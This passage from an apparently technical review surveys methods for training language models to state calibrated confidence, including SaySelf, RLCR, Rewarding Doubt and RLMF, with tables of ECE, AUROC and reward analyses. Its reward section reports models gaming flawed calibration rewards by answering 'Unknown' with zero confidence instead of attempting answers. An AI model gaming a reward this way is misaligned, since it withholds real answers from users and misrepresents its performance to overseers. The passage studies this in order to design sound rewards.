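| Training target | ECE, Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC, Qwen2.5-7B | ECE, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.226 | 0.612 | 0.261 | 0.559 |
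| 0% or 100% | 0.216 | 0.616 | 0.242 | 0.509 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.193 | 0.629 | 0.235 | 0.597 |
| Critiques | 0.179 | 0.644 | 0.176 | 0.630 |

For Qwen, the softer numbers alone gave most of the improvement in ECE. The critiques had a clearer advantage with the DeepSeek model, whose longer reasoning gives GPT-4o more to criticize.

Training on critiques also transferred better to new material. After training on StrategyQA, Qwen had an ECE of 0.57 on a set of altered mathematics problems, compared with 0.61 and 0.63 for the two kinds of numerical target, though all three scores are very poor. On the same problems, the DeepSeek model had an AUROC of only 0.35 after critique training, so it usually gave its wrong answers more confidence than its right ones. Replacing supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimization made little difference. In that setup, GPT-4o's critiques were the better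 responses and the model's own were the worse ones.

### One generation instead of 100 samples

After training, a SaySelf model writes its answer, rationale and confidence in one generation. Without training, getting this information for a new question would require sampling 100 responses, clustering them and using another model to write a summary. With the token counts above, the trained model generates 161 tokens, while the samples alone would take 6,000.

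Sampling moves to the training stage, where developers do it once, but it can still take a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues used about 147 GPU-hours to sample 50 responses to each training question, and under nine for fine-tuning. Sampling 10 responses per question took about 32 GPU-hours.

A single generation also loses some of the information in the samples. In Cacioli's second test, the number of correct answers among 10 samples had an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.77 for the confidence that the trained model wrote in one pass. A user could not reach 0.999 by sampling alone, because counting correct answers requires an answer key. The entropy of the model's first answer token is a fairer comparison because it also takes one pass and needs no key. Its AUROC was 0.70, somewhat worse than the trained model's written confidence.

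## Do rationales improve calibration?

Xu and colleagues tested whether rationales improve SaySelf's calibration by training the same model with and without them. They compared the two versions on HotpotQA and on five datasets that SaySelf had not trained on, and the version with rationales had the lower confidence error on all six. Four of the gains were small, such as the drop from 0.3750 to 0.3558 on HotpotQA. The other two were much larger, including a drop from 0.4294 to 0.2661 on HaluEval, a benchmark built around plausible false answers.

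### What SaySelf's comparison measured

Xu and colleagues call this error ECE, but the formula they print is the mean absolute confidence error:

(1/N) Σ |cᵢ − yᵢ|

where cᵢ is the confidence in answer i and yᵢ is its outcome, 1 or 0.

This measure favours claims of certainty, so it can penalize a useful rationale. Suppose a model gets seven of ten questions right. If it states 0.7 every time, its error is 0.42, although its true ECE is 0. If it states 1.0 every time, both are 0.30. A rationale that led the model to lower its confidence from 1.0 to the correct 0.7 would therefore look harmful.

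The measure also depends on accuracy. If a model answers a fraction a of questions correctly and always states the same confidence q, its error is q − a(2q − 1). When q is above 0.5, this error falls as accuracy rises. SaySelf's two versions differed in accuracy. On StrategyQA, accuracy was 0.596 with rationales and 0.422 without. If both versions had stated 0.8 for every answer, their errors would have been 0.44 and 0.55.

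The accuracy gap is odd because SaySelf writes its answer before its rationale, so the rationale can't help with that answer. Training on rationales might improve answers indirectly, but StrategyQA's questions are all yes-or-no, so an accuracy of 0.422 is worse than guessing. This suggests that something else went wrong in the version without rationales, such as answers in a form that the scoring did not recognize.

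ECE can never be higher than the mean absolute confidence error, because averaging within a bin lets errors in opposite directions cancel. If Xu and colleagues computed the formula they printed, SaySelf's true ECE on HaluEval was therefore at most 0.27 with rationales and at most 0.43 without. Either version could still have been better calibrated. Rationales are not necessary for good calibration, since ConfTuner trains without them and had a lower average ECE than SaySelf.

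### Leaving out the analysis at test time

Damani and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the standard, binned ECE. Their method, RLCR, is reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence. The trained model normally writes an uncertainty analysis, their name for a rationale, before stating its confidence. They prompt the model to identify specific points where the solution could be wrong, including ambiguities in the question and other approaches that might lead to a different answer, and to avoid generic statements.

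For the comparison, they gave the same trained model a prompt that told it to leave out the analysis. They also took a model trained with the ordinary reward, which counts only correct answers, and tested it with and without a request for an analysis. "Other datasets" in the table are averages over six sets of questions that neither model had trained on:

| Reward in training | Analysis at test time | Tokens, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Brier score, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | Brier score, other datasets |
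|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | No | 113 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 224 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary | No | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

With RLCR, the analysis cut ECE by two-thirds on HotpotQA and by about a fifth on the other datasets. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, too little to explain these gains. On HotpotQA there was little error left to remove, since even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.04 by chance with 1,000 questions and ten bins.

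The analysis helped the ordinary model less on HotpotQA, where ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Some of that drop may come from how Damani and colleagues obtained the model's confidence. They had the model write its confidence as part of the response when it gave an analysis, but otherwise they added the start of a sentence about confidence to the finished response and had the model complete it.

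The reward made a much bigger difference than the analysis. Even without an analysis, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.34 for the ordinary model with one. But the RLCR model had written analyses throughout its training, so leaving them out forced it into an unfamiliar format. This could have made its confidences worse and exaggerated the benefit of the analysis. Training with analyses could also have improved the confidences the model gives without them, which would understate the benefit. Separating these effects would require training an RLCR model that never writes analyses and comparing it with the original.

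### How much depends on what the analysis contains

Damani and colleagues also had the RLCR model write several analyses of the same answer. For most answers, the confidence varied little from one analysis to the next, which suggests that it didn't depend heavily on their wording. Averaging the confidences improved the Brier score only modestly. The confidences varied noticeably more when the model solved the question again each time. The solution therefore seems to affect the confidence more than the particular analysis does, although the analyses of one answer may have raised the same doubts every time.

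Better analyses may still lead to better confidences. In mathematics, RLCR's analyses were generic and often did not mention specific steps of the solution. Damani and colleagues therefore trained another version that first learned from the 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1, the larger reasoning model. On mathematics problems, this raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78 and lowered ECE from 0.10 to 0.08, while accuracy stayed almost unchanged at about 72%.

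Results on other subjects were less clear. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.66 and ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%, but also removed much of the apparent gain, leaving AUROC at 0.62 and ECE at 0.21. The extra training stage could also have changed the model in ways unrelated to the quality of its analyses.

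They also tested whether the analyses contain information that the solutions lack. They trained separate language models as classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct. Some classifiers read responses from the ordinary model, which had no analyses. Others read responses from the RLCR model, with the analyses but without the confidence numbers. At 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the classifiers that read the analyses had better Brier scores and ECE. At 7 billion, the two kinds did about equally well.

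A small classifier may need a rationale to identify a doubtful step that a larger one can find from the solution alone. If so, rationales mostly make existing information easier to use, and a capable model would gain less from writing them. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of responses came from different models, so the solutions differed as well as the analyses. A stricter version would give both classifiers the same RLCR responses and remove the analyses from one set.

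### Self-checking that nobody taught

A model can also develop something like a rationale without seeing one in training. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, fine-tuned two small models on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. They sampled ten solutions to each problem and used the share of correct answers as the confidence label. The loss covered only the confidence tokens, so the models were not directly trained on what to write in their solutions.

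The solutions changed anyway. By GPT-4.1's count, 20% of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's responses included self-checking phrases such as "let me double-check", compared with under 1.5% before training. Its average response grew from 227 to 289 tokens, mostly on problems where it then stated a low confidence. In the lowest confidence group, responses were nearly five times as long as the original model's.

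Calibration improved at the same time:

| Llama 3.2 3B | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | ECE, before | ECE, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 69% | 71% | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 41% | 57% | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 65% | 69% | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

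On MATH-500, up to half of the drop in ECE could come from higher accuracy. If an overconfident model's accuracy rises by 15 percentage points and its stated confidences stay the same, its ECE falls by about 0.15.

The same weights produce both the solution and the confidence, so training that changes the stated confidence can also change the text before it. This complicates any comparison between models trained with and without rationales. If a model is trained only on confidence numbers, its reasoning may still start to include expressions of doubt, which would serve as rationales. Doubtful text and well-calibrated confidence can also appear together without the text causing the calibration.

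Jang and colleagues found some evidence that the text was not the main cause. The trained Llama model's calibration was broadly similar whether they asked for its confidence before or after it wrote its reasoning. The early confidences were also useful. When the model initially stated 30% or less, they prompted it to try a different approach. This produced about 106 more correct answers across 226 such problems, though a second attempt might have corrected some answers without any special prompt.

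A version trained with random confidence labels was two points less accurate than the properly trained model, its ECE was 0.05 higher, and most of the extra length disappeared. The model therefore needs labels that reflect its accuracy to learn when to check its work. But the random-label version's ECE of about 0.11 is still far better than the original 0.21. Random labels can lower an overconfident model's average confidence, which reduces ECE even if the model learns nothing about which answers are wrong.

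### Does more reasoning lead to better confidence?

If self-checking helps, longer reasoning might make stated confidence more reliable even without a separate rationale. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 270 questions. They cut off the model's reasoning at a set number of tokens, or added "Wait" to keep it going if it stopped too soon. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.56 with no reasoning, 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens, and as high as 0.88 with longer reasoning.

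Accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%, but better answers do not seem to explain all of the improvement. On factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy barely changed, from 51% to 53%. Reasoning could not supply facts the model had not learned, but it made the model's confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

Podolak and Verma argue that the model has to write out alternative answers before it can judge how uncertain it is, and that it has no hidden confidence to report. To test this, they gave DeepSeek's reasoning to GPT-4o-mini and measured how uncertain GPT-4o-mini was about the answer DeepSeek would give. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this measure predicted DeepSeek's errors almost as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did (AUROC 0.84 compared with 0.85).

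That shows the text contains enough information to predict the errors, but DeepSeek might also have used other information. The rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.57, so they often ranked different answers as the most doubtful. Jang and colleagues' finding that a model can give good confidences before it reasons also counts against the argument. The results may differ because their model was trained to state its confidence and DeepSeek was not.

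*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compares six reasoning models with similar models that reason only briefly. The reasoning models did better on all three metrics (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of 36 comparisons. In the other three, the briefer models had a higher AUROC because they usually stated 95% confidence but dropped to 85% when the answer they had worked out was not among the multiple-choice options, a sign that they had made a mistake.

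Yoon and colleagues also asked each model for a confidence before it began reasoning, and again after stopping it at ten points along the way. The reasoning models' confidences generally improved as they went on. The other models showed no consistent improvement, so extra tokens alone are not enough to improve confidences. On one set of factual questions, these models' Brier scores were best with no reasoning at all.

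Ordinary models did improve when they copied the style of a reasoning model. Yoon and colleagues put three examples of such reasoning in the prompt for GLM-4, a 32-billion-parameter model. The model's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.15 to 0.03 and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80, while accuracy rose by less than two points.

Other results are less encouraging. Damani and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Mei and colleagues, which found that reasoning models are overconfident and can become more so as they reason more deeply. Wang and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B, which could write up to 8,192 tokens per response, yet fewer than 5% of its confidences on their training questions were below 0.5. Across eight sets of mathematics problems, it got 59% of its answers right and had an ECE of 0.34.

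They also varied the token limit for two versions of this model on the competition problems in AIME 2026. Both versions were trained with RLCR, but the second had already been trained on a more varied set of confidence labels. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the first had an ECE of 0.23 and the second 0.11. The second was better calibrated at every limit, with similar accuracy, so raising the limit did not make up for the difference in training.

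These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Podolak and Verma used AUROC, which ignores overconfidence. In their experiment, reasoning made the model much better at ranking its answers but left it badly overconfident. After a few hundred tokens of reasoning, its average confidence was about 95% for correct answers and 80% for wrong ones. With an accuracy of 63%, its overall average confidence was about 89%, so the ECE must have been at least 0.26.

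The effect of further reasoning also depends on how much the model has already done. Yoon and colleagues also used "Wait" to prolong reasoning, but only after the models had finished, and found no reliable gain. Podolak and Verma started from no reasoning, and most of their gain came from the first few hundred tokens. A SaySelf rationale is about that long, but it comes after the model has reasoned, so its effect may be closer to what Yoon and colleagues found.

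### Content or extra tokens?

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and each new token can use the results of earlier ones. Any text before the confidence, even irrelevant text, therefore lets the model do more computation. In RLCR's comparison, the analysis lengthened the response on HotpotQA from 113 tokens to 249. The gain in ECE could have come from the doubts in the analysis or from the extra computation.

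Yoon and colleagues came close to separating the two by editing a model's reasoning. They used the same version of DeepSeek-R1 as Podolak and Verma. GPT-4.1 either reworded the text to remove hedges such as "maybe", or deleted the passages where the model considered alternatives and changed course. In a separate test, they cut the final part, where the model assesses its own confidence. The model then gave a new answer and confidence based on the edited text. The second dataset in the table, NonambigQA, consists of factual questions with a single clear answer:

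| Reasoning given to the model | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Without hedges | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Without alternatives and changes of course | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

Removing the assessment of confidence, the part most like an uncertainty rationale, made little difference to calibration. Removing alternatives and changes of direction mattered far more, leaving ECE about as bad as with no reasoning, even though the rest of the text remained. If extra tokens were all that mattered, that text should have helped.

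This test is biased, however, because deleting the passages that gave reasons for doubt left the model with a one-sided case for its answer. That text could increase the model's confidence and cancel out any benefit from the extra computation. AUROC was still higher with the one-sided text than with none, so the remaining tokens may have helped somewhat.

Removing the hedges is a better test of wording because it leaves most of the text in place. It more than doubled ECE on TriviaQA but raised AUROC. The model stated either 95% or 65% almost every time, and the answers that got 65% were usually wrong. Words such as "maybe" therefore seem to affect the overall level of confidence, while the rest of the reasoning affects which answers get lower confidence.

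A SaySelf rationale comes after the answer, like the assessment of confidence, but it names rival answers, like the passages that mattered most. It may therefore help more when the earlier reasoning considers only one answer, as in the Howard Centre record, than when the model has already considered and rejected 1948.

Two kinds of control would test rationales directly. One is to replace each rationale with filler of the same length, such as a passage from an unrelated encyclopedia article. The other is to swap rationales between questions. Suppose the Howard Centre answer came with the rationale about Marie Curie's two prizes. Both original records had a confidence of 60%, so the new text would express a similar level of doubt, but none of its details would apply to the question. The table lists what each kind of text would give the model:

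| Text before the confidence | Extra computation | Suitable level of doubt | Relevant details |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rationale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rationale from a question with similar confidence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rationale from a random question | Yes | Only by chance | No |
| Filler of the same length | Yes | No | No |
| Nothing | No | No | No |

If filler text improved calibration as much as the model's own rationale, the gain would come from extra computation. If filler failed but a rationale from another question with similar confidence worked, the model would be responding to the general level of doubt. If only its own rationale worked, the gain would depend on the rationale's details. Each comparison should use Brier scores and AUROC as well as ECE, because text that merely lowers every confidence can improve an overconfident model's ECE.

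It would be safer to swap rationales between questions matched by the confidence the model states with no rationale. The confidence it states after its own rationale may depend on that rationale, so matching on it would let the swapped rationale carry some of the original's information.

A model that has always written rationales might give poor confidences after an encyclopedia passage simply because it has never seen one there, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on the same answers and confidences, with filler in place of every rationale. Damani and colleagues have released their models, so researchers can start swapping the text that precedes the confidence without any new training. That would show how far the confidence depends on the text, but a strong dependence would not prove that the text makes the confidence more accurate. A model that lowers its confidence whenever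 it reads a rationale expressing doubt will also do so when the doubt is unfounded.

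## What does reinforcement learning add?

SaySelf's fine-tuning data contain only correct answers, so the model gets no practice assigning low confidence to a wrong one. Reinforcement learning provides that practice, because the model answers the training questions itself and sometimes gets them wrong. But some reasonable-looking reward functions push every confidence score to an extreme, and others teach the model to stop answering.

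### SaySelf's reward

Xu and colleagues use the reward

R = 1 − 2(correct − c)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the Brier penalty for a single answer, doubled and subtracted from 1. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer gets 0.98 and a wrong one gets −0.62.

If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

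p[1 − 2(1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − 2c²]

The slope of this expression with respect to c is 4(p − c). It is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above p, so the expected reward peaks at c = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.52, while stating 0.3 or 0.9 gives 0.34.

With a linear reward, the model would do best by stating a confidence of either 0 or 1. Suppose a right answer stated with confidence c received a reward of +c and a wrong one received −c. If the answer had probability p of being right, the expected reward would be (2p − 1)c. This is a straight line in c, so it is highest at one end of the range. The best confidence to state would be 1 for an answer with a 51% chance of being right and 0 for one with a 49% chance.

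Xu and colleagues tested both parts of this argument on HotpotQA. Without reinforcement learning, the mean absolute confidence error was 0.3704. The full method reduced it slightly to 0.3558, but using a naive linear reward raised it sharply to 0.6129.

The size of that damage is odd because the mean absolute confidence error is also linear in c, so a model that had fully learned a symmetric linear reward should have done well on it. This could have happened if training pushed nearly every confidence to 1, including those that should have gone to 0. A model that always states full confidence has an error equal to its share of wrong answers, so 0.6129 would fit such a model if it got 39% of the questions right. The flaws of this measure also make the small gain from SaySelf's own reward hard to interpret.

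### Why a wrong answer can earn more

The derivation above treats the answer as fixed, but reinforcement learning can change the answer too. When confidence is calibrated, SaySelf's expected reward is 1 − 2p(1 − p). An answer with a 70% chance of being right, stated with a confidence of 0.7, gets 0.58 on average, but a response that is certain to be wrong, such as "Unknown", gets 1 every time if the model states a confidence of 0.

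RLCR, the method of Damani and colleagues, closes this loophole by adding a reward for being right:

R = correct − (correct − c)²

With calibrated confidence, the expected value is p − p(1 − p), which simplifies to p². The table compares the two rewards:

| Response | Expected reward, SaySelf | Expected reward, RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| 70% likely to be right, confidence 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 50% likely to be right, confidence 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
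| 30% likely to be right, confidence 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Certain to be wrong, confidence 0 | 1 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues prove a theorem with two parts. First, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the confidence c equals p, the answer's chance of being right. The added term does not contain c, so it does not change which confidence is best. Second, among answers with calibrated confidences, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right, because the expected reward is then p², which rises with p.

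Their proof also covers other scoring rules. Let λ be the reward for a right answer, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the calibration penalties for right and wrong answers given with confidence p. The model has no incentive to choose a worse answer as long as

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

The reward for being right must be at least as large as the extra penalty for being right, rather than wrong, after expressing doubt. For the Brier score, this extra penalty is (1 − p)² − p², or 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1. RLCR's λ of 1 is therefore just large enough.

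*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar condition for rewards whose bonus for a right answer can depend on the confidence. The reward must be proper, and when the confidence is close to 0, it must give a right answer at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR meets the second requirement because it gives both about 0 at that confidence. SaySelf fails it because it gives about −1 to a right answer and 1 to a wrong one.

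They also checked whether models exploit the loophole in practice. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with several rewards, including the Brier penalty alone, which has the same optimum as SaySelf's reward. The table shows accuracy afterwards. HotpotQA-Modified is a version of HotpotQA with some of the source passages missing, and DeepMath is a set of mathematics problems:

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy |
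|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 21% | 53% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53% | 10% | 0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63% | 20% | 51% |

With the Brier penalty alone, the model almost entirely stopped answering correctly. Doubling the penalty in RLCR's formula also reduced accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified, by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p, the chance of a correct answer, is below 0.5. The model therefore gets a higher expected reward on a hard question by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, with a confidence of 0, than by making an honest attempt. By the end of training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

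A faulty incentive doesn't always have this effect. On another set of mathematics problems, BigMath, accuracy on hard problems was 32% with the doubled penalty, the same as with the correctness-only reward. SaySelf's model did not collapse either. If it had answered everything wrongly with zero confidence, its confidence error would have been 0 instead of 0.3558. Earlier fine-tuning on correct answers may have made such responses too rare for reinforcement learning to reinforce, though Xu and colleagues' ablations do not test this.

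### Log loss, and keeping the answer fixed

The log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't meet the condition in Damani and colleagues' proof. At stated confidence c, its penalty is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The penalty for a right answer therefore exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by ln((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches 0, so no fixed reward for correctness is large enough to offset it on every question.

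Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states a calibrated confidence, its expected penalty is 0.61, so its expected reward is 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. Tan and colleagues calculate that giving such an answer is the better policy whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. When they trained the Qwen model with this reward, its accuracy fell to 20% on easy HotpotQA-Modified questions and 2% on hard ones.

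The log loss becomes safe if its weight is small enough and confidences can't get too close to 0 or 1. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, which satisfies the condition for every p above 1/203. With this weight, accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained only for correctness.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use the log loss and give no reward for correctness. They keep confidences slightly above 0 and below 1 so that the penalty stays finite. More importantly, they split each response into two steps. The model first generates an answer, and the training code then treats that answer as part of the input. Only the confidence tokens from the second step count towards the reward, so the model gains nothing by answering wrongly.

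They trained Llama 3 8B this way on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A classifier trained on the network's internal activations also had an ECE of 0.02, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.82. The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On commonsense questions, ECE went from 0.28 to 0.29, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

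Damani and colleagues object that both SaySelf and Rewarding Doubt optimize only for calibration, so a model could learn to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. This objection applies to SaySelf's reward, but much less to Rewarding Doubt, where the answer is already fixed. Updates to the confidence could still change later answers as a side effect, because the same weights produce both, but there is little sign of this in the accuracy figures. The drawback of the two-step design is that training cannot improve the answers.

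Bani-Harouni and colleagues don't train rationales, but their design would be easy to extend to them. The training code could hold the answer fixed and apply the reward to the rationale and confidence together.

### RLCR's results

Damani and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has no instruction training, and did no supervised fine-tuning in their main experiment. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of source text. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with only one, and a third with neither, so the model had to deal with questions that its sources could not settle.

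The table compares RLCR with the same model before training and with a version trained on a correctness-only reward. The third row adds a separate classifier, itself a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, to estimate the confidence of the correctness-only version. "Other tasks" are averages over six datasets:

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
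|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model seems to have stated a confidence of about 100% almost every time. In the table, its AUROC is 0.50 and its ECE equals its error rate (37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other tasks), as expected for a model that always states 100%. Its ECE on HotpotQA was lower than the untrained model's only because it got more answers right.

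RLCR lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also did slightly better than the separate classifier, which requires running a second large model. On the other tasks, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still a large error.

Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a similar pattern. RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics, compared with 0.26 for correctness-only training, and both answered about 73% of questions correctly. Here the classifier ranked answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.67.

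Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may transfer to new tasks partly because the correct confidence changes during training. As the model gets better at answering, it has to adjust its confidence to match. SaySelf's fine-tuning labels, by contrast, come from samples taken before training, so they become outdated as training changes the model.

In one variant of RLCR, Damani and colleagues added a warm-up on 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1. They prompted DeepSeek-R1 to check each solution step by step in at least 300 characters, as though it had written the solution itself. The warm-up brought RLCR's AUROC on mathematics level with the classifier's, but it also cut accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, below the model's 47.8% before any training. Damani and colleagues suggest the cause may be catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older abilities.

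### Choosing which errors cost more

The Brier score penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. If the true chance is p, stating c instead lowers the expected reward by (c − p)², whichever is higher. Tan and colleagues show that a reward can satisfy their condition without this symmetry. One of their rewards gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. With this reward, if an answer has a 50% chance of being right, stating 0.7 instead of 0.5 lowers the expected reward by 0.055, while stating 0.3 lowers it by 0.032.

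In the experiments, models trained with rewards that penalize overconfidence more harshly were generally less confident relative to their accuracy. This could suit a medical system, where a false assurance may do more harm than a needless warning. But such a reward also lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath problems to 33%, compared with 53% for correctness-only training, even though in theory it creates no incentive to answer wrongly.

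### How the reward reaches the rationale

Neither SaySelf's reward nor RLCR's scores the content of the rationale. RLCR also has a format reward, which requires each response to include an analysis section in the right place, but any text in that section satisfies the requirement.

The reward still affects the rationale because training adjusts the whole response. RLCR uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model generates a group of 32 responses to each question, and each response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes the tokens in a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

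Here is how this might work for the Howard Centre question with a group of four invented responses. The correct year is 1920, and the average reward is 0.195:

| Answer | Rationale | Confidence | RLCR reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | I may be confusing this with 1948, when it became a new town. | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.645 |
| 1920 | Some details may be inaccurate. | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.645 |
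| 1948 | The town may be older, possibly from 1920. | 0.3 | −0.09 | −0.285 |
| 1948 | I see no reason for doubt. | 0.9 | −0.81 | −1.005 |

The specific rationale and the empty one get the same advantage. The third response has the most useful rationale for a reader because it names the correct year as an alternative to a wrong answer, yet training makes that response less likely, though it penalizes it less than the overconfident fourth response.

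Over many questions, reinforcement could favor rationales that help the model state a more accurate confidence. In Podolak and Verma's experiment, a second model recovered similar confidences from the reasoning text alone, which suggests that such text can contain the necessary information. But the reward is the same for a true reason for doubt and a false one that leads to the same number. A stock phrase that the model uses only before a confidence of 0.3 would work as well as an accurate explanation. RLCR's results in mathematics are consistent with this, since the reward improved calibration but the analyses stayed generic.

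### Rewarding agreement with the model's own answers

In SaySelf and RLCR, the reward compares the model's stated confidence with whether its answer is correct. A reward can instead compare that confidence with the model's answer distribution, as distributional faithfulness requires. The two targets conflict when a model is consistently wrong. If it wrongly answers 1948 in every sample, a reward based on correctness is highest at a confidence of 0, and one based on the answer distribution is highest at 1.

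*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu et al., June 2026) introduced a method of the second kind, called RLMF. The model writes a confidence after each sentence of its response. The training code estimates the model's actual confidence in each sentence from how consistent that sentence is with other sampled responses, and rewards the model when its stated confidence is close to the estimate. Smaller rewards for correctness, factual calibration and format are meant to keep the model from sacrificing these qualities for faithfulness.

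RLMF also asks the model to predict how faithful its own confidences are. Let F be the share of sentences where stated and sampled confidence are close, and let P be the model's prediction of that share. The accuracy of the prediction is

Z = 1 − (P − F)²

For responses with above-average faithfulness, the part of the advantage that comes from faithfulness is multiplied by 1 + Z. Suppose this part is 0.20 and the confidences are faithful in 80% of sentences. If the model predicts that 90% are faithful, Z is 0.99 and this part grows to about 0.40. If it predicts 10%, Z is 0.51 and this part grows to about 0.30. Responses with below-average faithfulness get no multiplier, so an accurate self-assessment doesn't increase their advantage.

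Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 factual questions and tested on ten datasets. They measured faithfulness with a revised version of Yona and colleagues' score, on which 1 is perfect:

| Training | Faithfulness, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Faithfulness, Qwen3 8B | Accuracy, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers (Eikema and colleagues) | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
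| Reinforcement learning without the multiplier | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The multiplier made a modest difference for Llama and a very large one for Qwen. Without it, Qwen scored 0.75 on the kind of question it had trained on but only 0.20 on HaluEval. Part of the gain may have little to do with self-assessment, because the multiplier, 1 + Z, is never below 1 and so also strengthens training towards faithful responses in general. Training with the same constant multiplier for every above-average response would separate the two effects.

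The choice of training questions also mattered. Liu and colleagues had each model rate its own faithfulness on candidate questions, then trained it on those with the highest and lowest ratings. When they chose questions at random instead, Qwen's faithfulness was 0.76 and its accuracy dropped to 23%, even though training rewarded correct answers.

Llama's results also show some tension between faithfulness and accurate confidence. Its Brier score, which in this paper compares sampled confidence with accuracy, was worse with RLMF (0.26) than without the multiplier (0.20).

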